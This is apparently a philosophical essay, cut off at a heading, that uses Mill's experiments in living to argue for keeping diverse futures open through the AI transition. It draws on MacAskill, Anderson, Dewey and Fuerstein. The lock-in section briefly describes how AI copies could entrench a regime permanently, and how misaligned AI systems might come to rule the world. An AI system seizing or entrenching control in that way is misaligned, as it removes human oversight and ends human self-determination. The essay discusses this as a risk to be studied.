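# Experiments in Living as an Argument for Keeping Diverse Futures Open

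## Mill's experiments in living and the case for open futures

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted the worth of different ways of life to be "proved practically" by people who chose to try them. In chapter 3 he called such attempts "experiments of living", though the more common phrase today is "experiments in living". An experiment in living is an attempt by a person or group to live by a different practice or ideal, from which they and others can learn what it is worth. In this debate, a way of life is a connected set of practices, institutions and values by which people live, such as that of a monastery or a commuter suburb.

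Mill worried about custom and public opinion in Victorian England. In the 2020s, philosophers who think about the very long-term future applied his reasoning to the AI transition, a period they expect in which AI systems come to do most work and much research and shape many decisions. They fear that one set of values could become permanent during that period, before anyone knows whether it deserves to. If people find better ways of life only by trying many, permanently ending such experiments would prevent them from finding better ones.

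### Mill's argument from learning

Chapter 2 of *On Liberty* defends freedom of thought and discussion, and chapter 3 applies the same reasons to conduct. Mill argues that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths. He thinks agreement is worth having only when it results from the fullest and freest comparison of opposing views, and that diversity is a good until people get much better at seeing all sides of a truth. On his reasoning, a society in which everyone lives alike may have found the best way to live, but it has little means of finding out, because it has nothing to compare itself with.

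This rests on Mill's general view of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he held that all genuine knowledge, including ethical knowledge, comes from observation and experience. He denied that the mind can see moral truths directly. If he was right, nobody can work out from first principles alone which lives are good. People have to live them, and they or others have to observe how those lives go.

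Mill admitted that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice. But those few begin new practices and notice when something that used to be true no longer is, and everyone else gains by watching them. He wrote that unusual ways of acting need the freest possible scope so that people can see, in time, which of them deserve to become customs. Meeting people unlike himself is also generally what first draws a person's attention to the faults of his own type, the merits of another, or the chance of combining the two. Mill credited Europe's progress to this variety and blamed its absence for what he took to be China's stagnation. He aimed this part of the chapter at readers who did not want liberty themselves but might, he thought, tolerate it in others if they stood to learn something.

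The freedom Mill defended has limits. People may act on their opinions at their own risk, in matters that do not primarily concern others, as long as they do not injure anyone else. A writer may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who tells an angry crowd the same thing outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment. Gifted innovators gain no authority over others. They can claim only "freedom to point out the way", and Mill thought that a power to compel others would corrupt them as well as stunt the people they compelled. The argument is also conditional, because Mill held that different experiments are useful "while mankind are imperfect". He gave no sign of expecting that imperfection to end soon, but a case for diversity that rests on ignorance weakens as people learn more.

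### Two other arguments in the same chapter

Mill also valued individuality for reasons that readers easily confuse with the argument from learning. He distinguished them when he asked why an adult should not simply follow custom. He granted that custom is evidence of what experience has taught other people. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Their interpretation may also be correct but not suit the person. And even a good and suitable custom does nothing to develop a person who follows it merely because it is the custom.

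Mill also argued that different lives suit different people. He observed that a man cannot get a coat or a pair of boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thought a life was no easier to fit than a coat. A way of life that keeps one person's faculties in their best order can be a burden that crushes all inner life in another. On this argument, variety is good because people differ, so it would still be good if everybody already knew which life suited whom.

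Mill worried that people who let others choose their plan of life would not develop their own powers. Choosing takes observation, judgment, foresight and self-control, which he compared to muscles that improve only with use. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He wrote that replacing the men and women of his day with these automatons would be a considerable loss, even though he thought those people were poor specimens. Someone steered by others onto a good path might come to no harm, but Mill asked what that person would be worth as a human being.

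Only the worry about narrow or misread experience supports what philosophers call an epistemic defense of diversity, which values diversity as a means to knowledge and not as good in itself. The distinction matters when the argument has to persuade people who disagree about nearly everything. Mill's praise of choosing rests on a particular view of what makes a life worth living. A strict Calvinist could reject that view, and Mill expected this, since he spent several paragraphs attacking the Calvinist ideal of obedience. The epistemic defense assumes less at the outset, because a Calvinist, a socialist and a hedonist can each admit that they might be wrong about how to live, or at least that other people are wrong and could learn better. It is also the most fragile of Mill's arguments, because it fails if the learning does not happen or has finished, while the arguments from fit and from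 development survive.

### The morally exploratory world and the long reflection

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, brought the idea into debate about AI with his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Effective altruism urges people to use evidence of what helps most when deciding where to give money and time. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill argued for a "morally exploratory world", one that keeps its options open so its moral views can keep improving, and he likened this to Mill's case for liberty as a competition in which the best ideas win. He proposed mostly familiar liberal means, such as free speech, which lets better ideas spread, and fairly free migration, which lets people leave unattractive societies for attractive ones.

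MacAskill's less familiar proposal is the charter city, a city with its own laws. He suggested founding charter cities based on almost every social structure anyone can imagine, including Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, to "find out, empirically" which brings about the best society. Matt Johnson, who quotes the passage in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), finds it alarming. He objects that actual people live in cities, and he doubts they would vote to become subjects of the anarchist one. He adds that scholars can already compare existing societies and study failed ones, and that Marxism in particular has been tried. MacAskill cites the success of the special economic zone that Deng Xiaoping created in Shenzhen in 1979, where average yearly income grew two hundredfold in forty years. Johnson thinks this shows only that market reforms worked in China much as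 they had in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Much of that is fair, but the historical record Johnson appeals to is a record of lived trials, many of which did terrible harm to people who never agreed to take part. His real complaint is that we already have enough results, at least about government and economics. That disputes how much we still have to learn, but it doesn't show that lived trials can't teach us. His point about consent is stronger, because Mill's experimenters choose for themselves which mode of life to try.

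Alongside the charter cities, MacAskill proposed the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in his blog review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before spreading to other stars or fixing any values permanently. He also thought that keeping options open in the meantime would favor political experiments and more cultural diversity. Yet he named reason, reflection and empathy, and persuasion based on them, as the most important ways moral views improve.

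MacAskill therefore relies on both argument and trial, with people debating the good life in the long reflection and testing ways of living in the charter cities. He also denied that a society proves its worth by outgrowing others, since neither higher fertility nor faster economic growth makes it morally better. That qualifies his later remark that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. They have to win because people compared societies and chose them, since spreading by conquest or birth rate is no evidence of a way of life's value.

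Hanson welcomes more experiments with policies and institutions but distrusts the other proposals. He doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. His more serious objection is that any power strong enough to hold the world in a long reflection, or to stop some nations from outgrowing others, is itself the most likely source of frozen values. MacAskill had already conceded part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which some institutions must be locked in to prevent a worse lock-in of everything.

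Schliesser (2023) raises another objection in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. MacAskill hoped that "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values would guide the future. Schliesser replies that preserving a plurality of values differs from accepting deep moral disagreement, which also means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views. A community that regards exploration as a temptation is also part of the world's diversity. The objection bears on liberal neutrality, the requirement that political arrangements not rest on the superiority of one conception of the good.

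### Viatopia

Three years later, MacAskill (2025) gave the goal a more general form in *Better Futures*. He introduced "viatopia", his name for a state from which society can steer itself toward a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He wrote that in such a society, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral points of view could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He proposed aiming for this halfway point because he thought people should act as though they have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like".

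In January 2026 MacAskill devoted an essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), to the concept, whose name means "by way of this place". A teenager without life plans can still see that a good education will keep options open, and lost travelers can head for higher ground without knowing where they should end up. MacAskill counts the long reflection as one proposal for what viatopia might be. He lists things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also lists conditions for steering well, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

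MacAskill sets viatopia against two rivals. The first, utopianism, means working out the ideal society and aiming at it. He argues that its record is bad, because people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found them obviously wrong. The second is to drop grand visions and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favor but thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, will bring too many huge problems at once. Someone will have to choose between speeding AI up, to cure disease and create abundance, and slowing it down, to gain wisdom and security. Solving the most urgent problem first does not settle that choice, and it may favor short-term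 gains over long-term flourishing.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with notes, defines viatopia numerically. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of value among all the ways the future could go, as a very well-informed observer today would weigh them. If *V* is the value of that outcome, a society is a viatopia when the expected value of its future is at least 0.5 × *V*. For example, a society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 0.9 × *V* and a 40 percent chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 0.54 × *V*, so it just qualifies.

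This definition doesn't mention diversity, so a uniform society that happened to be heading the right way would meet it. MacAskill lists open options and flourishing moral variety as likely features of viatopia, which requires an argument that they help a society find the right direction. Mill's argument from learning is one such argument. MacAskill points towards it in his notes, where he offers his morally exploratory world as one possible account of viatopia. He places it beside the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people may leave any of them, and nobody may impose an ideal on the rest.

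Two readers of the essay raised objections. David Mathers fairly asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The analogies of the student and the lost travelers partly answer this, because it is often easier to see what would help a search than what it will find. Wei Dai made the harder objection that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a plan to let the better ones win presupposes a standard that nobody shares. Experiments in living may help here, because seeing a community thrive or fall apart can sway people whom no argument would move, although they would still have to agree on what counts as thriving.

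### Lock-in, and why AI might make it possible

Lock-in is an event after which one set of values or institutions persists for an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it more exactly, calling a feature of the world locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before some moment, but are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set after it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, though he finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a trap nobody can escape, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course and never do.

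History gives some reason to doubt that anything of the kind could happen. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, officials drift from their instructions, and rivals invade. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove these sources of change. Their argument goes by steps:

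- Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed specification of values, or a whole mind that holds them, without loss over millions of years.
- AI systems can do all the work on which an institution's survival depends, so it no longer needs human officials with aims of their own.
- To stop those systems from drifting, the institution can start up a fresh copy of the original for every hard decision, or put the question to many copies with slightly different histories and take a majority vote.
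- If the institution also has unrivaled economic and military power, it can watch potential challengers cheaply and keep backups in many places.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They argue only that this is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to try. Their conclusion also assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, a problem the three describe as unsolved. They add that failing to solve it would probably not return the world to normal, since misaligned AI systems might end up ruling it. Rule by such systems could end human experiments in living just as permanently.

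MacAskill adds routes that affect diversity more directly. People who live indefinitely could hold power indefinitely, and he asks readers to imagine Stalin with an uploaded mind and copies of himself in every government post. Once people can design the minds that come after them, a regime can create a population that never feels dissent, so it need not suppress any. The same could happen without a dictator if each generation gave its successors the moral views of the day. Mill feared that habit alone could have a similar effect. He wrote that people "speedily become unable to conceive diversity" once they have gone some time without seeing it, so he urged resistance early in the process.

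The decisive moment might also come well before the technology is complete. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and uses those twenty years to gain forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Hanson is skeptical of the whole picture. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change greatly, and that software that could in principle last forever rots in practice. These examples count against inferring stable values from immortality alone, but they count less against an institution that keeps its original decision-makers on file and consults them, which no firm or nation has ever been able to do. Hanson's stronger point is that such an institution would first have to dominate everyone else, and he doubts that any single power will.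 MacAskill replies, in effect, that dominance is not strictly necessary, because several powers could each freeze their values within their own borders if defense became permanently easier than attack.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Mill nor MacAskill sets the argument out step by step, but their reasoning, joined to the fear of lock-in, comes to this:

1. We do not yet know which ways of life are best.
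2. Living a way of life teaches things about its value that people cannot learn otherwise.
3. Many different trials teach more than one.
4. Others can read the results, compare them and take them up.
5. Society can keep its options open until the results arrive, at acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that the AI transition should not permanently remove diverse ways of life.

MacAskill holds a strong form of premise 1. As Stein summarizes his view in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, future people will probably have greater insight than people today, who should therefore avoid fixing values on their behalf. Johnson would resist that, since he thinks centuries of experience have already vindicated liberal democracy. The argument needs only the weaker claim that some large questions about how to live are still open. The AI transition is likely to add new ones, such as what people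 should do with their days when machines do most of the work.

The argument depends most on premise 2. Without it, a good enough argument or a capable enough AI could settle which lives are best, and nobody would need to live them first. MacAskill himself gives some reason to doubt the premise when he notes that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the long reflection might not take very long in calendar time. But while faster minds can speed up a debate, it is much less clear that they can speed up a childhood or the third generation of a commune.

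The next two premises are about what lets people learn from other communities' trials. Premise 3 requires trials that differ from one another, because a single community may learn that its own life is bearable and still know little about what it gave up. Premise 4 concerns social conditions. Only a community's members learn from its trial unless outsiders can see how the community fares and could copy it if they wished.

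Premise 5 concerns the losses from delay, which could postpone cures and abundance. These losses must be weighed against option value, the expected gain from putting off an irreversible choice until people know more. Some measures seem to sacrifice little, such as MacAskill's suggestion in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless someone renews them. Others, such as slowing AI development itself, could sacrifice a great deal. How much loss is acceptable depends on the other premises, because the more people can still learn from lived trials, the longer it is worth waiting for them.

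The argument opposes changes after which nobody could experiment with ways of living again. It does not require society to preserve every culture. Ways of life may still die out when members leave or children choose differently, and an experiment that nobody may abandon is a poor test of a way of life. Society may also forbid ways of life that injure others, as Mill allowed.

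## What living a way of life can teach about its value

Most people would agree that a commune can learn from experience which crops feed it and which rules keep the peace, but it is much less obvious that anyone could learn this way whether a commune is a good place to spend a life. A reader commenting on Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) argued that no trial can settle what the good is, whether everybody's happiness, the will of God or something else, because that is a matter of principle. On this view, people can test paternalism, revolution or capitalism as ways of achieving the good only after they agree on what it is. If this is right, premise 2 fails where it matters most. Diverse communities would produce better techniques for people who already agreed about the good, but the Calvinist and the hedonist would go on disagreeing whatever happened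 in those communities.

### Mill's breakdown as a test of Bentham

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) argued that Mill's upbringing had tested Jeremy Bentham's conception of the good, and that the conception had failed. Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that pleasures differ in quantity but not in kind. On his view, pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

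Mill's father, James Mill, was Bentham's ally and taught his son at home. He believed that people love or hate things because experience has linked them with pleasure or pain, so a teacher should link pleasure with whatever benefits humanity. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalled that his teachers had tried to create these links through praise and blame, reward and punishment. Their method worked for several years. Mill wanted to reform the world, and he thought his happiness was safe because he had tied it to a goal he could always make progress toward but never fully achieve.

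In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at that instant, and realized that he would not. He went on working out of habit, but he took no pleasure in his books or his cause and doubted that he could bear to live this way for more than a year. Within six months he came across a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy resolves to take his dead father's place in the family. Mill wept and was relieved to find that he could still feel. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a pleasure in quiet contemplation that his habit of analysis did not destroy.

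In Anderson's reading, Bentham's conception of the good could neither explain this crisis nor get Mill out of it. Mill's end had failed him, since he still knew how to campaign for reform. He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail. Anderson's criterion, which Schliesser quotes, is that a conception of the good must give a person a "personally compelling" self-understanding and must explain and resolve the person's predicament, accounting for the recovery as well as the crisis. Mill's new outlook, which gave the cultivation of feeling a central place, did this for him.

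Anderson's claim about explanation is slightly too strong. Mill did at first explain his misery with his father's psychology. He thought that praise and reward had tied his pleasures to reform only artificially, and that years of analysis had worn the ties away. But he could see nothing that would create new ties in such an analytical mind, so this explanation implied that he would stay miserable, and his recovery refuted it.

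A bigger difficulty is that Mill's own verdict on the episode sounds like a discovery about means, which the objector would accept. Mill wrote that he never wavered in his conviction that happiness is the end of life, but had learned that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as an art or the improvement of mankind. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, replies that Mill's idea of what happiness consists of had changed, and now included developed capacities for feeling and for appreciating beauty. Clark rejects a rival reading, on which Mill's tastes merely changed, as when people lose a sweet tooth and come to like olives, because Mill experienced the change as uncovering needs that his education had starved.

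That is weak evidence by itself, since a person can mistake a new taste for a discovery. But even on the most cautious reading, Mill had spent years pursuing happiness in a form he could not live by, and neither he nor his father had foreseen the problem. The word "happiness" cannot guide anyone who does not know what happiness consists of. Mill learned what it consists of by living, so the distinction between means and ends leaves more for experience to teach than the objector supposes.

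One life cannot test a conception of the good for everybody, however. Mill's friend John Roebuck, a fellow radical, read Wordsworth at Mill's urging and decided it was the poetry of flowers and butterflies. He found his own feelings a nuisance and wished them deadened. Perhaps a life without much cultivation of feeling failed Mill but suited Roebuck. That would support Mill's point that different lives suit different people at least as much as it supports his argument from learning. Mill also had a more general worry, that if reformers made everyone free and comfortable, pleasures that struggle and privation had kept alive would cease to be pleasures. Nobody could test this in 1826, but whole societies will find out whether he was right if AI makes them rich.

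Mill also compared his low state to that of Methodist converts at their first "conviction of sin". A Methodist preacher could have attributed his misery to sin and might have cured it by converting him, and Methodism would then have passed Anderson's test too. People can use her test to learn that a conception of the good has failed them, but it is much less useful for choosing among the conceptions that would have worked.

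### Dewey on value judgments as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) gave a more general account of how experience bears on what we should pursue. Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with his distinction between valuing a thing and judging whether it is worth valuing. A child who reaches for ice cream values it. A lactose-intolerant woman who loves ice cream but gets a stomach ache every time she eats it has to ask whether she should go on eating it. Suppose she decides to switch to the lactose-free kind. She predicts that she will avoid the pain, enjoy the taste and be glad she switched, and she tests the prediction by eating it. Anderson sums up the general form of such judgments as "try it, you'll like it".

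Dewey treated ideals of life in the same way, as hypotheses about how to live. On this account, someone who judges monastic life to be good is predicting that people who live it, knowing what it requires and leads to, will value it. Monks who find their prayers empty after ten years have evidence against the prediction. So do monks who remain content but notice that they have stopped caring about anyone outside the monastery, because the prediction covers the wider consequences of a life as well as its immediate satisfactions.

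Dewey answered the objection that all this concerns only means by arguing that people do not have finished ends before they look for means. For example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a ditch. The only log that reaches across is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. By the time she has worked out how to reach the lake, she no longer wants to go. People also discover how much they care about things by choosing between them. A man who has always bought cheap, durable suits may give more weight to style when he needs a suit for job interviews, and may end up valuing style more than he did before.

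A critic can answer that the walker gave up the lake only because she already cared about not getting hurt. Dewey accepted this, since every deliberation takes some values for granted. But people can question those values on another occasion, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on them. Experience can therefore bear on any end, though never on all ends at once. This is a good answer to someone who thinks no evidence can bear on ends, but it will not persuade someone whose standard lies outside human life. A Calvinist who believes that God commands a way of life need not abandon it because people find it miserable. Dewey refused to recognize divine commands as a standard at all, but Premise 2 requires only that how a life goes for people is some evidence of its worth. Many religious people could accept that while also judging a life by other standards.

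Dewey also thought that no single way of life is best for all times and places, just as no single house is. Circumstances change and people keep imagining new possibilities, so the inquiry never finishes. This makes his version of the argument more durable than Mill's, which applies only while mankind is imperfect. His view is also hard to reconcile with the hope that a long reflection could settle humanity's values permanently.

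### What slave emancipation tested

In several lectures, Anderson applied Dewey's method to the history of slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as societies experimenting with free labor, and examines what people at the time thought the experiments were testing.

Defenders of slavery made claims that could be checked against events. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes the many books in which American slaveholders assured readers that slaves were content and better off than northern wage workers, because an owner would not cast them out when the price of cotton fell. Many people also assumed that without coercion freed people would work only enough to subsist. Even opponents of slavery made dire forecasts. Tam recounts in *Why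 Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that the French philosopher Condorcet thought slavery violated human rights, yet imagined that immediate emancipation would bring mobs, revenge and the collapse of the plantation economy. He wanted most slaves to wait decades for their freedom, though he wanted women to have equal rights at once.

The claim that slaves were content was the easiest to check. Slaves kept escaping north, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Anderson calls this incredibly powerful evidence. This seems right, because the people who fled knew slavery from experience and took great risks to leave it.

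The evidence about work was less clear-cut. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein summarizes Anderson as finding that economic incentives were enough to keep people productive, and that as countries industrialized, their prosperity came to depend much less on plantation labor anyway. These economic results mattered morally because the fear of ruin rested largely on the belief that black people were lazy by nature.

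On the plantations, however, things often went much as the planters had expected. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed the French colony that became Haiti, decided that only force would keep laborers on the estates. In *Freedoms Won*, Beckles and Shepherd describe how he ordered freed plantation workers to return to the plantations where they had lived before abolition or face arrest. After 1838, freed people in Jamaica and elsewhere in the British Caribbean left to work their own plots wherever they could get land. In the American South, freed families resisted working in gangs under an overseer, and many landowners eventually let them farm separate plots for a share of the crop.

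White observers, including abolitionists, took the shorter hours and falling production as signs that freed people could not handle freedom. Tam reports that Anderson thinks they misread the evidence. Freed people were growing food for their families instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time at home. They wanted to be their own bosses, which was what white observers meant by freedom when they thought about themselves.

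So the same facts could support a racist prediction or undermine it, depending on who interpreted them. Freed people had to show what they wanted freedom for by refusing some terms of work and demanding others, because output figures could not show it. Anderson concludes that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help set them up and interpret them. She argues that in all three countries, freed people's participation made labor freer than many white abolitionists would have made it from their moral arguments alone.

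Not everyone who takes part in a practice learns from the experience. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Anderson opened one lecture with John Newton, a deeply religious man who traded in slaves without moral scruples. He looked back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Newton had firsthand experience of the trade, but as a slave trader rather than a captive. His case fits Anderson's view that power over others makes people morally blind.

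Tam doubts that Anderson's account explains Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. Slaves took no equal or direct part in the campaign in Britain, and the British public arguably already knew that slavery was wrong. Tam thinks campaigners succeeded by convincing Britons that the trade dishonored their nation. If she is right, Britons abolished the trade by acting on what they already knew, not on something an experiment in living had taught them. Her objection does not address the later disputes over free labor, but it illustrates how a society can improve morally without learning anything new about value.

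Emancipation is also limited in what it can teach about which way of life to choose. In the interview Anderson says she is studying what people owe each other. Discovering that slaves reject slavery does not help anyone choose between a monastery and a suburb. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, whom Schliesser discusses, thinks experiments in living can explore both rules for living together and conceptions of the good. Emancipation is strong evidence about the rules. It is also some evidence about the good, since many freed people chose a small farm over plantation wages, but nobody designed or recorded those choices as a comparison of ways of life.

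### How practice changes what people feel

Anderson's account of emancipation is mostly about predictions that turned out false. Michael Fuerstein, a philosopher at St. Olaf College, argues that practice also educates the emotions through which people notice what matters to others. He begins by observing that people often come to approve of a change after it happens, which is hard to explain if moral progress comes from debate. Reformers had largely failed to persuade their opponents before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Opposition to the ruling was massive and faded only over many years.

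Fuerstein explains this with psychological research. Emotions play a large part in moral judgment, and how people feel about a group depends heavily on what contact they have had with it. Friendships between groups tend to reduce hostility and anxiety, and researchers have linked integrated schools to lower implicit bias. A society that keeps groups apart therefore deprives its members of the experience that would show them what is wrong with separation. In his taxation example, people often oppose redistribution because they think the poor are lazy. They think so partly because rich and poor seldom mix, which is itself partly a result of the tax system under dispute. Imagining new arrangements doesn't help much either, because people imagine them with the feelings they formed under the old ones.

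Fuerstein's remedy is the democratic experiment, a deliberate change in social practice, made under broadly democratic conditions to find out whether it would resolve some group's grievance. His main case is same-sex marriage. Opponents predicted dire consequences, and the evidence went against them, but Fuerstein puts more weight on the effects of personal contact. As more gay couples married and raised children openly, heterosexual Americans met them as neighbors, colleagues and fellow parents, and came to see gay families more accurately and sympathetically than argument had led them to. He thinks desegregated schools did something similar for white Americans' view of black Americans, though he calls that experiment radically incomplete.

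The research on contact makes this mechanism plausible. How much it contributed is harder to judge, because court arguments, public protest and a great deal of storytelling took place in the same years, and Fuerstein says they all mattered. His experiments also differ importantly from Mill's, whose participants volunteer. In Fuerstein's cases, a court or legislature may change the rules for millions of people who object, expecting that many of them will later be glad of it.

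Fuerstein's example of wilderness is more closely related to how to live. Governments protected wild places and encouraged people to spend time in them, and he believes this gave people an emotional capacity to appreciate nature for more than its economic uses. If so, someone who had never left the city could understand every argument for conservation and still lack some of the evidence for it.

### Whether people come to like whatever they live with

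If practicing a way of life shapes people's feelings, it may lead them to favor that way of life, whatever it is. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the classic study of this problem. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unconsciously trim their desires to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The contentment of people who have never had an alternative is therefore poor evidence that they live well. Slaveholders' reports that their slaves were content, for example, would have been poor evidence that the slaves lived well even if the reports had been true.

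The problem affects benevolent experiments too. Robert Owen, a factory owner and later a famous socialist, ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century and presented it as an experiment that proved his principles of education and management. But Schliesser points out that Owen arranged for the villagers to learn those principles from a very early age and expected them to adopt them. Their approval would therefore have been weak evidence that the principles were good.

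Fuerstein considers the objection that if a movement for even more dehumanizing racial segregation had won instead of the civil rights movement, people raised under it might well have come to think it just. He replies that a democracy needs only some of those who suffer most under a bad arrangement to recognize the injustice and put it into words. They can then use free speech, votes and courts to recruit others. Bad changes therefore tend not to last, while good changes tend to last because they bring excluded people into ordinary social life, where others lose their unwarranted objections to them.

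Mill's breakdown supports the assumption that adaptation is rarely complete. Few children can have been trained more thoroughly in one conception of the good, yet the training failed when he was twenty. Elster also suggested a partial safeguard. If people want to live a certain way and are really free not to, necessity has not shaped that desire. A monk's satisfaction is therefore better evidence of the value of his way of life if he knows the outside world and could leave.

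Lock-in could remove all of these protections. MacAskill imagines a regime that designs its population never to feel dissent. Everyone would be content and nobody would voice a grievance. Because nobody could see their way of life as going badly, people could learn nothing about its value by living it.

### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Having a child is her best-known example. People without children cannot know what it will be like for them to be parents. Once they are parents, they judge parenthood by values that their child has helped form. If a parent and a childless person each endorse their own life, it is unclear whose judgment should count.

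Part of this strongly supports premise 2. If certain experiences teach what no description can, then people who have not had them lack evidence, however clever they are. But the change in values is a problem, because it seems to leave nobody able to compare the two lives fairly.

Mill trusted people who had experienced two pleasures to judge which was better, and called such people competent judges. Yet he admitted that some people who have experienced higher pleasures settle for lower ones, which he explained by saying that the capacity for nobler feelings is easily lost. Clark defends him by comparing competent judges to oil painters, who can see the difference between two whites that look the same to everyone else. Practice makes them better witnesses, though still fallible ones. The comparison is fair where training plainly sharpens perception. But defenders of any demanding way of life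 can say that everyone who leaves it has lost the capacity to appreciate it, and then no departure ever counts as evidence against it.

Dewey would not have seen the change of values as a problem in itself, because learning about value involves changing what one prizes, as the man with the new suit did. He would have asked whether the new values deal better with the difficulty that the old ones could not resolve. Anderson reads Mill's crisis in the same way. After he recovered, Mill could explain why his earlier life had failed him, but at twenty he could not have explained the life he went on to lead. Where there was no crisis, though, this test cannot show which values are better. A person who was happy without children and is happy with them has no failure to explain, and may be able to say only that both lives were good.

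If people move between two ways of life in both directions, and most of those who have tried both end up in the same one, their choices give a reason to prefer it even where one convert's testimony would not. This evidence is available only when people can return to their earlier way of life, which is impossible after becoming a parent.

### Historical cases chosen because they ended well

Emancipation, school desegregation and same-sex marriage all had results that Anderson, Fuerstein and most of their readers approve of. Cases chosen this way can show that moral improvement sometimes follows from practice, but not how often practice makes things worse. Fuerstein asks whether same-sex marriage is an outlier, and doubts that any perfectly general argument links moral progress with better moral understanding. He observes that the most prominent cases of moral progress gave some group more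 freedom to express and pursue what matters to it, which brought the group into wider contact with everyone else. But he finds this pattern among cases that people already recognize as progress, so it does not resolve the selection problem.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging changes in a society's norms by the process that produced them rather than by their results. If a society changed its norms because it had reduced its biases or tried out a different way of living, that is a reason to believe the change was progress, whatever one thought of the new norms beforehand. This avoids assuming in any particular case that the new norms are better. It still assumes that these processes usually lead to better norms, and the only way to check that is to look at their whole record, including the failures.

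The historical record is mixed. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, lived with the results and repealed the ban in 1933, much as Dewey would have hoped. But the American South, after its experiment with free labor, built a system of racial segregation that survived into the 1960s. Fuerstein can reply, correctly, that the South was not a democracy for the black citizens it kept from voting. But this reply narrows his claim, because most societies have excluded some people in this way for most of history.

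Mill would have been wary of drawing moral laws from a few episodes. In his *Autobiography* he says he came to think that politics could not be a science of specific experience, and he faulted the historian Macaulay for treating it like experimental chemistry. The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Allen Buchanan defend deliberate social experimentation, which might give a better record than history because people could write down their predictions before they knew the results.

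Premise 2 can be true despite a poor record, because it requires only that some lessons come from living a way of life, not that practice reliably improves morals. Mill's collapse and the freed people's demands are good evidence for that, even if many other experiments in living taught people nothing or the wrong thing. The poor record matters more for premise 5, because a society weighing the losses from delay needs to know how often people learn the right lesson from trials, and it cannot work that out from a few well-chosen cases.

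## Whether reasoning or simulation could replace lived trials

Lived trials are slow and can hurt people. Mill's education took up his whole childhood before it failed him, and freed people in the Caribbean spent decades fighting over what free labor meant. If AI systems could reason about ethics far better than people, or could simulate whole societies accurately, humanity might learn the same lessons sooner and without the harm, in which case Premise 2 would fail.

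### The case for reflection

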